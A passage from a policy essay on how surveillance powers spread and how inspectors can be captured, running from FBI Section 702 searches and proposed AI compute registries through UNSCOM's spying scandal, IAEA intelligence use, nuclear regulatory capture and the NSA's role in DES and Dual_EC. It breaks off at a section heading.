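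Agents ran some searches through the filtering tool, which let them skip the approval and the written reason, and both the audits and the yearly count missed those searches. The FBI has since switched the tool off. The Brennan Center argues that the number of searches for 2024 is therefore probably unknowable, and that similar tools make the 2025 figures incomplete too. The Justice Department has also heard that some agents read through the data by hand instead of searching it. Part of the fall in recorded searches may therefore reflect a change of method.

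### Do the searches catch threats?

The agencies reply that refusing to reuse data they lawfully hold can leave a threat undetected. In August 2001, for example, an FBI analyst misread the rules separating intelligence from criminal work and kept criminal investigators out of the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack a plane two weeks later.

In their 2026 report, PCLOB's staff worried that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline were discouraging agents from running searches they should run. Their best example is from 2023, when the FBI stopped an American who had picked out infrastructure sites for a possible attack. Agents had first identified him and searched the data for him less than a month earlier. The report also credits such searches with helping to bring home American hostages.

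Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) found this emphasis notable because the watchdog has usually focused on misuse. The board had one member left and could not vote on the findings. The examples may still be accurate, but the evidence that caution is causing harm is weak. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had systematically studied why searches fell, and the inspector general's witnesses relied mainly on anecdotes.

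The full board's view had been much less favorable in 2023. It found "little justification" for the value of nearly five million searches that the FBI ran between 2019 and 2022, and the government could not name one criminal prosecution that arose from them. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, selected these passages from the board's own text.

The Record reported that only 28% of searches found anything in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. An empty result can still be useful, for example by clearing someone who shares a name with a terrorist. Of the 7,413 searches in 2025, the FBI classed 786 as mainly meant to protect the person it searched for, and 3,934 as concerning a target or subject of one of its investigations.

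The strongest examples don't show that agents need to search without a court's permission. Sharon Bradford Franklin, who chaired the board in 2023, argued that the FBI could likely have shown probable cause in those cases, or relied on consent or an emergency exception. When agents asked potential victims for their email addresses so they could check for threats, the board knew of no one who had refused.

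Supporters of a strict rule should take seriously the risk, noted by the 2023 board, that agencies blocked from searching Section 702 data could sometimes get similar information through other powers with weaker safeguards. Overall, the published evidence supports letting agencies reuse data for specific, approved reasons, but it gives little support to the millions of routine searches.

### What could happen to AI monitoring data

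The officials who run a registry of AI chips would hear the same argument. A tax inspector could point out that the registry already held the evidence of a fraud, and that ignoring it would let a criminal go free. No state has adopted the monitoring system that Scher and colleagues propose, so the second uses in this table are projections:

| Data the monitors would hold | Reason for collecting it | Projected second use |
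|---|---|---|
| Who owns AI chips and where they are | Finding undeclared clusters | Tax audits, tariff cases and other trade enforcement |
| Where AI researchers work and travel | Detecting banned research | Immigration checks on foreign researchers |
| Who rents computing power | Catching a banned training run split between customers | Inquiries into a customer's unrelated business or politics |
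| The data inside a training run | Checking what the run is for | Searches for evidence of ordinary crime |

Powers to monitor AI development would probably spread first to trade enforcement, because customs officers and treaty monitors would be looking for many of the same smugglers. They could plausibly spread to immigration enforcement too. The 2024 law already requires at least one agency to have search rules that let it check every foreigner applying to travel to the United States against Section 702 data. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of some taxpayers, and the agreement soon faced a court challenge.

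A search for a forbidden training run could expose political work as well as private data. Suppose a hospital and a political campaign rent chips from the same company, and inspectors suspect from the company's records that someone is hiding a large run. They might have to examine both customers' work to rule them out, and could come across patients' records or a model of how voters respond to different messages. Officials could likewise end up reading the data of a university team that studies government censorship. States have already used arms inspections as cover for spying, so a promise to look only at the computing would not reassure everyone.

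MINARET suggests how political surveillance could begin without anyone intending it. An American official might suspect that China was paying campaigners to oppose the treaty and ask the monitors which of those campaigners had rented computing power. Each such request could sound reasonable by itself, as the Army's did in 1967.

The natural protection would be a purpose limitation, a rule that information collected for one purpose may not be used for another. The FBI's record suggests that the rule needs to be built into the system. If tax and immigration officers have no account on the registry, they can't search it by default, and every exception needs approval from someone who can refuse.

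### "Dangerous AI research"

A ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations leaves officials fairly little to interpret. They can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, and a judge with a technical adviser can check the calculation. Developers might dispute whether two runs count as one, but an official who wants to investigate a much smaller project has to persuade somebody to change the threshold.

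The draft treaty's ban on "dangerous AI research" could be stretched much further. Scher and colleagues define such research as work that advances towards superintelligence or endangers the agreement's verifiability. They describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, but also write that these "may eventually expand". Almost any work that makes training cheaper could count as an advance towards superintelligence, including a hospital's efforts to cut its computing costs.

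The second half of the definition worries me less as science than as politics.

Security researchers who publish a flaw in the chip sensors would make the agreement harder to verify, and a critic who shows that the inspections don't work might too. A government could use that wording to silence both without interpreting it very broadly.

Officials can promise to use a broad term narrowly, but the promise doesn't change the law. Congress accepted such a promise in 2024, when it extended Section 702 orders to almost any service provider with access to communications equipment, apart from places like homes and restaurants. The Justice Department promised to use the wording only for the type of technology company that had prompted the change. It has told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) that it is keeping the promise, but a later Attorney General could drop it.

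A numerical threshold helps limit the spread of surveillance powers only if people can see it. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified, so the NSA director could lower it and bring many more models under the order without outsiders noticing.

### Thresholds that have to fall

A public compute threshold has a different weakness because it must keep falling to restrict the same capabilities. Scher and colleagues would allow changes after the agreement takes effect. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to fall to 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>t</sup> after *t* years. The table applies the same reduction to the level at which developers need approval and uses the draft's assumption that one H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

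| Years after the start | Ceiling on training runs | Level at which approval begins | Time for one H100 to reach the approval level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 116 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 39 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 13 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 4 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 34 hours |

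The limit of sixteen chips outside monitored facilities would shrink to one after about two and a half years. By the fourth year, a student with one chip could need government approval for a weekend's work. Progress might be slower if the research ban worked, but the monitors would then be relying more on the ban, which is the vaguer of their two powers.

Monitors could come to hold information about far more people without any change of purpose. Strictly speaking, this would not be mission creep, and an inspector checking for violations would find none, because nobody would have misread a mandate or misused a database. But other agencies would have more reason to ask for the information.

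Legislators could require a vote on each reduction in the monitoring threshold, or set a floor below which it may never go. Voting would make each expansion of monitoring public, but the vote might come too late if algorithms improved suddenly. A floor would protect students and small firms, but governments would have to accept the risk that someone eventually trains a dangerous model below it.

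## International inspectors who depend on spy agencies

A registry of AI chips inside one country would be accountable to that country's government. A treaty between rivals would probably need international inspectors too, and they would rely on intelligence services to tell them where to look, because they have no satellites or informants of their own. The services would want something in return, since inspectors can legally enter places that spies struggle to reach. They may be tempted to use the inspectors as cover, and if the inspected country finds out, it has a good excuse to expel all the inspectors.

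The best-documented case is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, and the United States seems to have secretly placed spies among the inspectors.

### Inspectors start to listen

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took the lead on nuclear sites. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, expected a quick technical job, since Iraq could not freely sell its oil until it complied.

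In *Rolf Ekeus* (Yale-UN Oral History, 2000), Ekeus described the incident that changed his mind. Satellite intelligence had led a team to a suspected nuclear site, where Iraqi officials refused to let them in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of trucks leaving from the back. Their colleagues chased it in hired sedans until the Iraqis started shooting, and Ekeus ordered them to withdraw.

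UNSCOM asked governments for help. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, formally under UNSCOM's command, and shared satellite pictures. At least 40 other countries also contributed, according to TIME, and many sent intelligence officers or weapons experts to join the teams. The pictures still needed checking. Ekeus recalled that when his helicopters took a closer look at suspicious activity, about 90% of it was innocent.

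In 1995 a defecting Iraqi general revealed that the units hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. Anyone who listened to their radio traffic to find weapons would also learn about the president's security. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, got radio scanners from Israeli intelligence, and Ekeus approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks, then sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The results came too late to help during an inspection, but they showed how the Iraqis moved things out of the inspectors' reach.

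The United States took over in March 1998 and replaced the scanners with automatic devices that sent intercepts to the NSA. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a *Washington Post* article that describes the new arrangement. Only the new chairman, the Australian Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see the intercepts. Israel had supplied full transcripts, but the NSA supplied only partial ones. American officials said they passed on everything relevant, but UNSCOM could not check this. At one point UNSCOM officials were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and inspect the raw material.

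### The antennas in the camera relays

UNSCOM knew about the scanners, but its chairmen apparently knew nothing about a second operation, which Gellman (1999) revealed in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*

UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites remotely, partly with video cameras. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's unnamed sources and classified documents, the American technicians who built and maintained these stations were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in them to intercept microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These signals travel in narrow beams that aircraft and satellites have trouble catching, so the operatives placed some relays near important points in the military network.

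This had very little to do with banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. An American official explained that his government wanted its own access to Iraqi military communications, without depending on a multinational body. The CIA told Duelfer about the operation so that UNSCOM's staff would not interfere, but nobody told Ekeus or Butler.

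Officials had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections but thought discovery unlikely, which proved optimistic. UNSCOM technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals whenever a U-2 flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad suspected an American listening operation and reported it to Tehran. Britain's GCHQ intercepted his message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, but apparently got no answer.

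Ekeus did not believe the story at first, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. A year later he said he did not know whether an undercover operation had taken place, but that if it had, it was "stupid beyond belief".

The official denials were also less complete than they sounded. On 6 January 1999, after the first press reports, Butler insisted that UNSCOM had "never conducted spying for anybody". *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) quoted James Rubin of the State Department as saying that the United States had never worked with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". His wording did not rule out collecting information for another purpose and then using it against the regime. The next day, officials confirmed the interception that UNSCOM knew about and called any extra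 intelligence a bonus. In late February the State Department was still dismissing charges of espionage as propaganda for Saddam. When Gellman asked about the relays, the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat a categorical denial.

### What the spying cost

UNSCOM had already left Iraq by then. It withdrew in December 1998, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let it back. William Arkin, a *Washington Post* analyst quoted by the media-watch group FAIR, linked the choice of targets to the "unprecedented intelligence bonanza from UNSCOM".

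Iraq began obstructing inspectors in 1991, years before anyone installed a relay, so the spying did not cause the obstruction. But it made reviving UNSCOM much harder. Russia, China and France already wanted a less confrontational inspectorate, and the disclosures strengthened their case. The Security Council did not agree on a replacement until December 1999, and inspections resumed only in November 2002, according to UNA-UK. Iraq had no inspectors for almost four years, although the United States had badly wanted them there.

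### Intelligence in one direction

The replacement was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Its organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published, looks like a list of repairs to UNSCOM:

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mainly on loan from governments, which paid them | UN employees, with unpaid outside experts only in special cases |
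| Where intelligence arrived | Several places, in Blix's impression | The chairman and one small office |
| What governments could learn | Edited inspection reports, if the chairman agreed | Nothing in exchange for their intelligence |
| Equipment | US operatives installed and maintained the camera relays | An UNMOVIC division was responsible for installation and maintenance |

UNSCOM's formal rules were fairly strict. Ekeus made every inspector sign a contract not to report to a government. In Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities*, he defended borrowing staff as a way to get good people without creating a permanent bureaucracy. But borrowed inspectors would eventually go back to their old employers. According to the NZ Herald, Ake Sellstrom, a Swedish member of UNSCOM, told Swedish television that one colleague had copied too many documents and that others had visited their embassies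 at night.

Blix put a single intelligence professional in charge of assessing tips from governments. Each government decided who else could see its tip and whether inspectors could act on it. In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*, Blix said he had followed the same practice at the IAEA and would "throw out" anyone he found working for another agency.

UNMOVIC could not follow the one-way rule completely. It had to tell governments what kind of information it needed, and asking about a particular factory revealed its interest in that factory. It also used surveillance aircraft that governments supplied, and a government flying the aircraft could presumably see the images. Still, no disclosure on the scale of the camera relays has emerged about UNMOVIC.

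### Checking the case for war

By February 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections in Iraq, while the United States was preparing to invade. UNMOVIC's independence was most useful for checking the intelligence services' claims.

Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, credited the intelligence services with a tip that had led inspectors to a private house containing documents on enriching uranium with lasers. Other tips led to sites with nothing illegal, or with ordinary munitions. US Secretary of State Colin Powell had shown the Council two satellite pictures of trucks at a munitions depot as evidence that Iraq was removing banned weapons before inspectors arrived. Blix pointed out that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine.

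In March, Blix reported that inspectors had found no evidence of the mobile biological-weapons units or underground factories that intelligence agencies had described, according to Scoop's *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain*. The same day, the IAEA told the Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Its staff had found errors that a careful reader could catch with an internet search. In the 1990s, international inspectors had examined thousands of aluminium tubes identical to those the American government now linked to nuclear weapons, and experts had ruled out that use, as SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* recounts.

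The invasion went ahead on 20 March, and American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Blix had said that large quantities of chemicals were unaccounted for, but that this did not prove they existed. Inspectors could test a government's evidence in public, but they could not make the government wait for the results.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The IAEA has dealt with national intelligence for longer than either of the commissions that inspected Iraq. Before 1991 its inspectors generally visited only sites that a country had declared, so Iraq could run a secret programme alongside its inspected one. After that failure the agency became more willing to use outside information. Governments brief a few of its staff, who compare the material with satellite pictures, trade records, the country's own declarations and samples from earlier inspections. The agency can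 use a tip to justify a question or a request for access, and then looks for its own evidence.

Iran shows how well this can work. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and IAEA inspections then found that Iran had violated its obligations, as Wasil and colleagues recount. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France gave the agency intelligence about an enrichment plant under a mountain near Qom, only days after Iran had admitted to building it. In 2018 Israel publicly identified a warehouse in Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared, which was evidence that did not depend on trusting Israel.

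Documents are harder for inspectors to check than dust samples. In 2005 the United States showed the IAEA papers, reportedly from a laptop, that described Iranian work on a missile warhead suited to a nuclear weapon. Iran called them forgeries. The agency was allowed to show Iran some of the material but not to give it copies of much of it, so Iran had to answer accusations without being able to examine the evidence properly. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, complained about this. His successor, Yukiya Amano, published a detailed account in 2011 and judged the information credible overall, because more than ten countries had contributed to it and the technical details, names and dates were consistent with one another and with the agency's own findings.

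Several countries may repeat a mistake if they share a source, so agreement among their reports is weaker evidence than a physical sample. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to nuclear weapons before the end of 2003, and that it had no credible signs of such work after 2009. These findings supported much of the original intelligence, but not the claim that an organised weapons programme was still going on.

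Leaks have made the disputes worse. In 2012 the Associated Press published a graph, supplied by officials from a country critical of Iran, that seemed to show Iranian calculations for a nuclear explosion. Physicists quickly spotted a gross error in it. Iran has also accused the agency of exposing scientists whom assassins later killed, and of passing information to Israel. Iran has not published conclusive proof, and the agency denies misusing its information. But after UNSCOM, such accusations from an inspected country don't sound absurd. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

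### Covering the secrets that don't matter

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most carefully designed method for protecting a site's secrets that are unrelated to chemical weapons. Under "managed access", the inspected country may limit what inspectors see as long as it makes every reasonable effort to settle their suspicion another way.

Suppose inspectors suspect that an aircraft factory with a secret coating for military jets is making nerve agent. Its managers are allowed to lock away papers, cover machines with sheets and log off computers. They can let inspectors pick some rooms at random instead of entering every one. They can also insist that chemical tests report only the presence or absence of banned substances, so a sample from the floor would reveal any nerve agent without giving away the recipe for the coating.

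These rules matter most for the convention's challenge inspections. The inspected country cannot refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, though it can take up to 108 more hours to let the team into the site. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, can stop a request only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. An ally of the accused country would therefore need 30 other members to vote with it, whereas the draft treaty on superintelligence would let either superpower block an inspection alone.

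In the 28 years to 2025, no country used this power, although the OPCW rehearses for it. When evidence emerged that Syria had used chemical weapons, governments preferred special fact-finding missions. A country that accuses another may have to reveal how it knows, will look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and can expect a demand to inspect its own factories in return. The right may still deter some cheating, though probably less than it would if countries had used it.

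### Ninety-nine ways to check a treaty

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in an Alva Myrdal Centre database at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. They published their findings in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* after a two-day research event in April 2026.

In treaties between two countries, the parties inspect each other in 95% of monitoring mechanisms. For thirteen years, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of mechanisms, compared with 4.9% for two-country treaties. Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect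 each other.

In this database, all ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as spy satellites, are in bilateral agreements, as are all seven bans on concealment. A worldwide AI agreement that protected national spying would therefore have no precedent in the database.

The sample is small, though. The database has only 99 mechanisms, so 4.9% of the bilateral ones is at most four cases, and the tenfold difference between 4.9% and 47.4% depends on those few cases. Several mechanisms often come from the same treaty, so they are not independent examples. The data also describe what negotiators wrote down, which may be a poor guide to whether the inspectors caught anyone. The database includes nothing after 2015, and none of its agreements deals with frontier AI models.

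Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors to investigate anomalies. They also want some anomalies to trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states have been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful protector. Automatic triggers would solve that problem, but the choice of threshold would matter a great deal. Most alarms could be false, judging by Ekeus's 90%, and whoever chose the threshold would decide whose data centres get searched.

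### Accountable to governments

Voters cannot remove an international inspector. UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, and when the scandal broke, the UN secretary-general's spokesman said that the secretary-general had "no operational oversight" of the commission. Ekeus liked this freedom. When a single government told him what to do, he replied that he would obey only a joint decision of the Council. UNSCOM's overseers did worst on access to the facts, one of the four tests of accountability, because the Council could not supervise an operation that one of its permanent members was hiding from it.

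Governments also had influence through money. In an interview that the United Nations holds, Ekeus said the United States blocked funding from the UN's budget, so he had to ask countries for contributions. He said he once signed six-month staff contracts with only two months' money left. UNMOVIC instead got a share of Iraq's oil revenue, according to its *Basic facts* (2002). This made it less dependent on donors. UNMOVIC had to report every three months, consult 16 outside commissioners and submit to a UN audit. The IAEA answers to a board of 35 countries.

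These arrangements let governments supervise inspectors but do much less to stop a government from misusing them, because that government helps run the supervision. In January 2003 an NSA official even asked GCHQ to help spy on members of the Security Council before a possible vote on Iraq. The public learned of it because Katharine Gun, a GCHQ translator, leaked the request. The press had also exposed the spying through UNSCOM, although the *Washington Post* withheld details of the scanner operation for months at the request of American officials.

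A legislature could forbid its own intelligence service from placing agents in an AI inspectorate and have an inspector general verify compliance every year, but it would have no such control over other countries' services.

### When the inspected object is a file

An American who examined an Iraqi missile might learn how it worked but could not take it away. A model's weights are a file, so someone who copies them has the model itself, and the theft may go unnoticed because the owner still has the original.

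UNSCOM's camera relays would be far more dangerous in a data centre, where a monitoring device with a hidden transmitter might send out what the inspected company most wants to protect. An UNMOVIC-style ban on sharing information with governments would not help if the equipment itself was leaking data. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet such devices extensively, and engineers are working on ways to answer an inspector's question without exposing the data.

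Managed access would also be harder to arrange. The aircraft factory could cover its secret coating because the inspectors were looking for something else. An inspector who needs to know whether a model is dangerous has to test the model itself, which the developer wants to keep secret. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspectors would have to decide whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a banned substance is present, which takes more judgment.

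The people able to make that judgment would be expensive to hire. By one estimate, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If a new inspectorate could not pay enough, it might have to borrow experts from governments or AI companies, and would then have the same problem of divided loyalties as UNSCOM.

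Counting would also be less useful for AI models. Iraq had imported 819 Scud missiles, and Ekeus's team tried to account for each one by checking test records and asking how many Iraq had fired in its wars. Inspectors would have no such total for copies of a model. They could watch a company delete a forbidden model and still not know whether another copy existed. Counting chips would work better, because chips can't be copied the way files can.

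## When the monitor wants the technology

Inspectors who examine a foreign AI model may be handling a file that their own governments would like to keep. An intelligence service that tests domestic models faces the same temptation. The NSA decides which American models are dangerously good at hacking, and hacking foreign networks is a large part of its work. It could make decisions that suit its own needs even if nobody bribed or lobbied it.

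### Who captures a regulator?

Regulatory capture usually means that companies have gained control of the officials who are supposed to restrain them. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry normally "acquires" its regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. Only the state can lawfully compel people, so companies try to use that power, above all to keep out competitors. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

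Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture too easily. They cite a much-quoted letter of 1892, in which a corporate lawyer advised a railway president not to fight the new railway commission because it would come to see things the industry's way. The letter shows what one interested man predicted, but not what the commission did. They want anyone alleging capture to provide three things:

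- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards a special interest
- deliberate action by the special interest that plausibly caused much of the shift

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. So a conflict of interest at the NSA would not by itself be a reason to stop testing AI models.

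Carpenter and Moss write mostly about industries, though they accept that other interests can capture a regulator. Their test is hard to apply to an agency that uses the technology it restrains. Investigators can look for an industry's influence in meetings, donations and job offers, but here the regulator and the interested party may share a director. The officials may also sincerely believe, sometimes correctly, that whatever helps the agency helps the country.

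### Promoting and policing the atom

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and left the commission responsible for making weapons, promoting civilian reactors and protecting the public from those reactors.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a group of nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission. It was one of the most powerful committees Congress has ever had. It handled atomic legislation for both chambers, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. But most of its leading members wanted more reactors built sooner. In 1956 they backed a bill to make the government build some itself because they thought private industry was too slow. The committee had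 access, independence and power, but it shared the commission's main goal.

That year a group of power companies applied to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers reported that they lacked the information to be confident it could run there without endangering the public. The chairman, Lewis Strauss, refused to publish their report, and in August the commission issued a construction permit. It argued that the applicants could settle the safety questions before applying for an operating licence, and the Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but this did not harm the public.

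The Joint Committee did respond to the secrecy. A dissenting commissioner had told Congress about the advisers' report, and in 1957 Congress required the commission to publish such reports and hold public hearings on reactor licences. The committee's leaders wanted the industry to grow, but they disliked having information withheld from them.

The commission continued to hold back awkward findings. A study it published in 1957 estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When its experts updated the study in 1965 for larger reactors, their drafts estimated as many as 45,000 deaths. The commission told the Joint Committee that the damage could be greater than the 1957 study had suggested, but it published no new figures and released the working papers only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

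The commission also neglected research on emergency cooling, the system meant to flood an overheating reactor with water. The division that ran the safety research was also developing a new type of reactor, and it favoured that work when money was short. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water failed to reach the simulated core. At hearings that began in 1972 and lasted more than a year, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety calculations. The commission then tightened the rules.

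The withheld studies are good evidence of bias, because the commission knew that publishing them might slow the industry it was promoting. Its defenders could still say that reactors had killed no member of the American public, and that cheap electricity was in the public interest too.

### What the 1974 split changed

By 1974 many supporters of nuclear power also wanted a separate regulator, since few people trusted safety assurances from an agency that promoted reactors. Congress abolished the commission that year. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while promotion and weapons went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

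The new regulator, the NRC, inherited much of its staff and many of its habits from its predecessor. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission found that the NRC still showed traces of its predecessor's promotional outlook and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Eighteen months before the accident, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as one later did at Three Mile Island, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

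Davis-Besse had problems again in 2001, when the NRC let its owner postpone a safety inspection by several weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money. The NRC was not responsible for promoting reactors, so this was much closer to the kind of capture that Stigler described.

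The split also left out the government's own weapons plants, which the Department of Energy continued to run and largely regulate itself. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, looking for environmental crimes, and the contractor later pleaded guilty. Cleaning up the weapons sites will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Congress created an independent safety board for them in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations.

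Separation was still worthwhile because it gave the safety staff their own budget and leaders, and nobody could overrule them for the sake of a reactor programme in the same agency. It did much less to protect them from industry pressure, and it did nothing about the state's most secret projects.

### A code standard with a short key

The NSA has never had such a split. Its director is responsible both for intercepting foreign signals and for protecting the government's most sensitive networks. Before his appointment as director, Joshua Rudd called these and the job's other roles "equally important and interconnected" in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026). Interception and protection can conflict badly over encryption, because Americans and foreigners use the same codes.

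In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a public code for banks and government offices. IBM submitted a design, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. The resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 had a 56-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 56 bits allow about 72 quadrillion. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that a $20 million machine, which a spy agency could afford but a criminal probably couldn't, could try them all in about a day.

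Critics of DES also distrusted its S-boxes, the tables it uses to scramble data. IBM had changed the tables after talking to the NSA, and neither would explain why. A hidden pattern in the tables could have let the agency read anything encrypted with DES.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design of the Data Encryption Standard, though it had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. According to an NSA internal history declassified much later, the agency had pushed for a 48-bit key and settled for 56 bits.

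The suspicion about the tables turned out to be wrong. In 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new way of attacking codes and found that DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, who helped design DES at IBM, later revealed that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had built the tables to withstand it. The NSA had asked them to keep the attack secret.

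So the NSA helped protect the public against an attack that nobody outside could have tested for, while pushing for a key short enough for a rich attacker to guess. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. At the same speed, a 48-bit key would have taken about 13 minutes and a 64-bit key almost 20 months.

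NIST chose the replacement differently, through an open international competition that began in 1997. Cryptographers tried to break one another's entries in public, and NIST picked a Belgian design.

### A random number generator with a possible back door

The case against the NSA is much stronger for Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST approved in 2006. Encryption needs random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often read the messages.

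The generator uses two published points on a curve, P and Q, and a secret number, *s*. At each step it multiplies P by *s* to get its next secret number, and multiplies Q by that new number to produce its output. It drops 16 bits of the output before releasing it.

Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result on an ordinary computer. However, whoever chose the points could have kept a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. An attacker who knows *d* can take one block of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Each guess gives a candidate for the point *s*Q. Multiplying the correct candidate by *d* gives *s*P, which reveals the generator's next secret number. The attacker can check each guess against the next output and then predict everything that follows.

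The NSA supplied the points. In 2004 a NIST cryptographer, John Kelsey, asked where Q had come from. A contractor working on the draft replied that it was in essence the public half of a random key. He added that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing Q and had barred him from discussing it publicly. In 2007 two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a conference how the back door could work. NIST kept the generator. The standard let users create their own points, but a product needed the NSA's points to get government certification.

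In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on files from Edward Snowden describing an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, that among other things tried to influence commercial encryption standards. The *Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered a weakness in Dual_EC, a random number generator used in encryption. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

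The NSA has never admitted to having *d*, and nobody has published it. Michael Wertheimer, then the agency's director of research, wrote in 2015 that it should have dropped its support as soon as outsiders found the possible trapdoor, and called its failure to do so "regrettable". His apology was for the delay and leaves open whether the agency planted one. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the secrecy about Q, and the Snowden files provide the evidence of motive that Carpenter and Moss would ask for.

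The possible back door also helped intruders attack the network company Juniper, which used Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own version of the point Q. In 2012 the intruders replaced that point with another, which probably let them read customers' private traffic. Juniper discovered the change only in 2015.

NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC within days of the 2013 reports, and formally removed it in 2015. A panel of outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to feel free to reject the NSA's advice. NIST now promises to credit the NSA's contributions publicly. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, which is reasonable given what the agency knows, but NIST should have more staff of its own who can challenge the agency's advice.

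### Keeping or revealing software flaws

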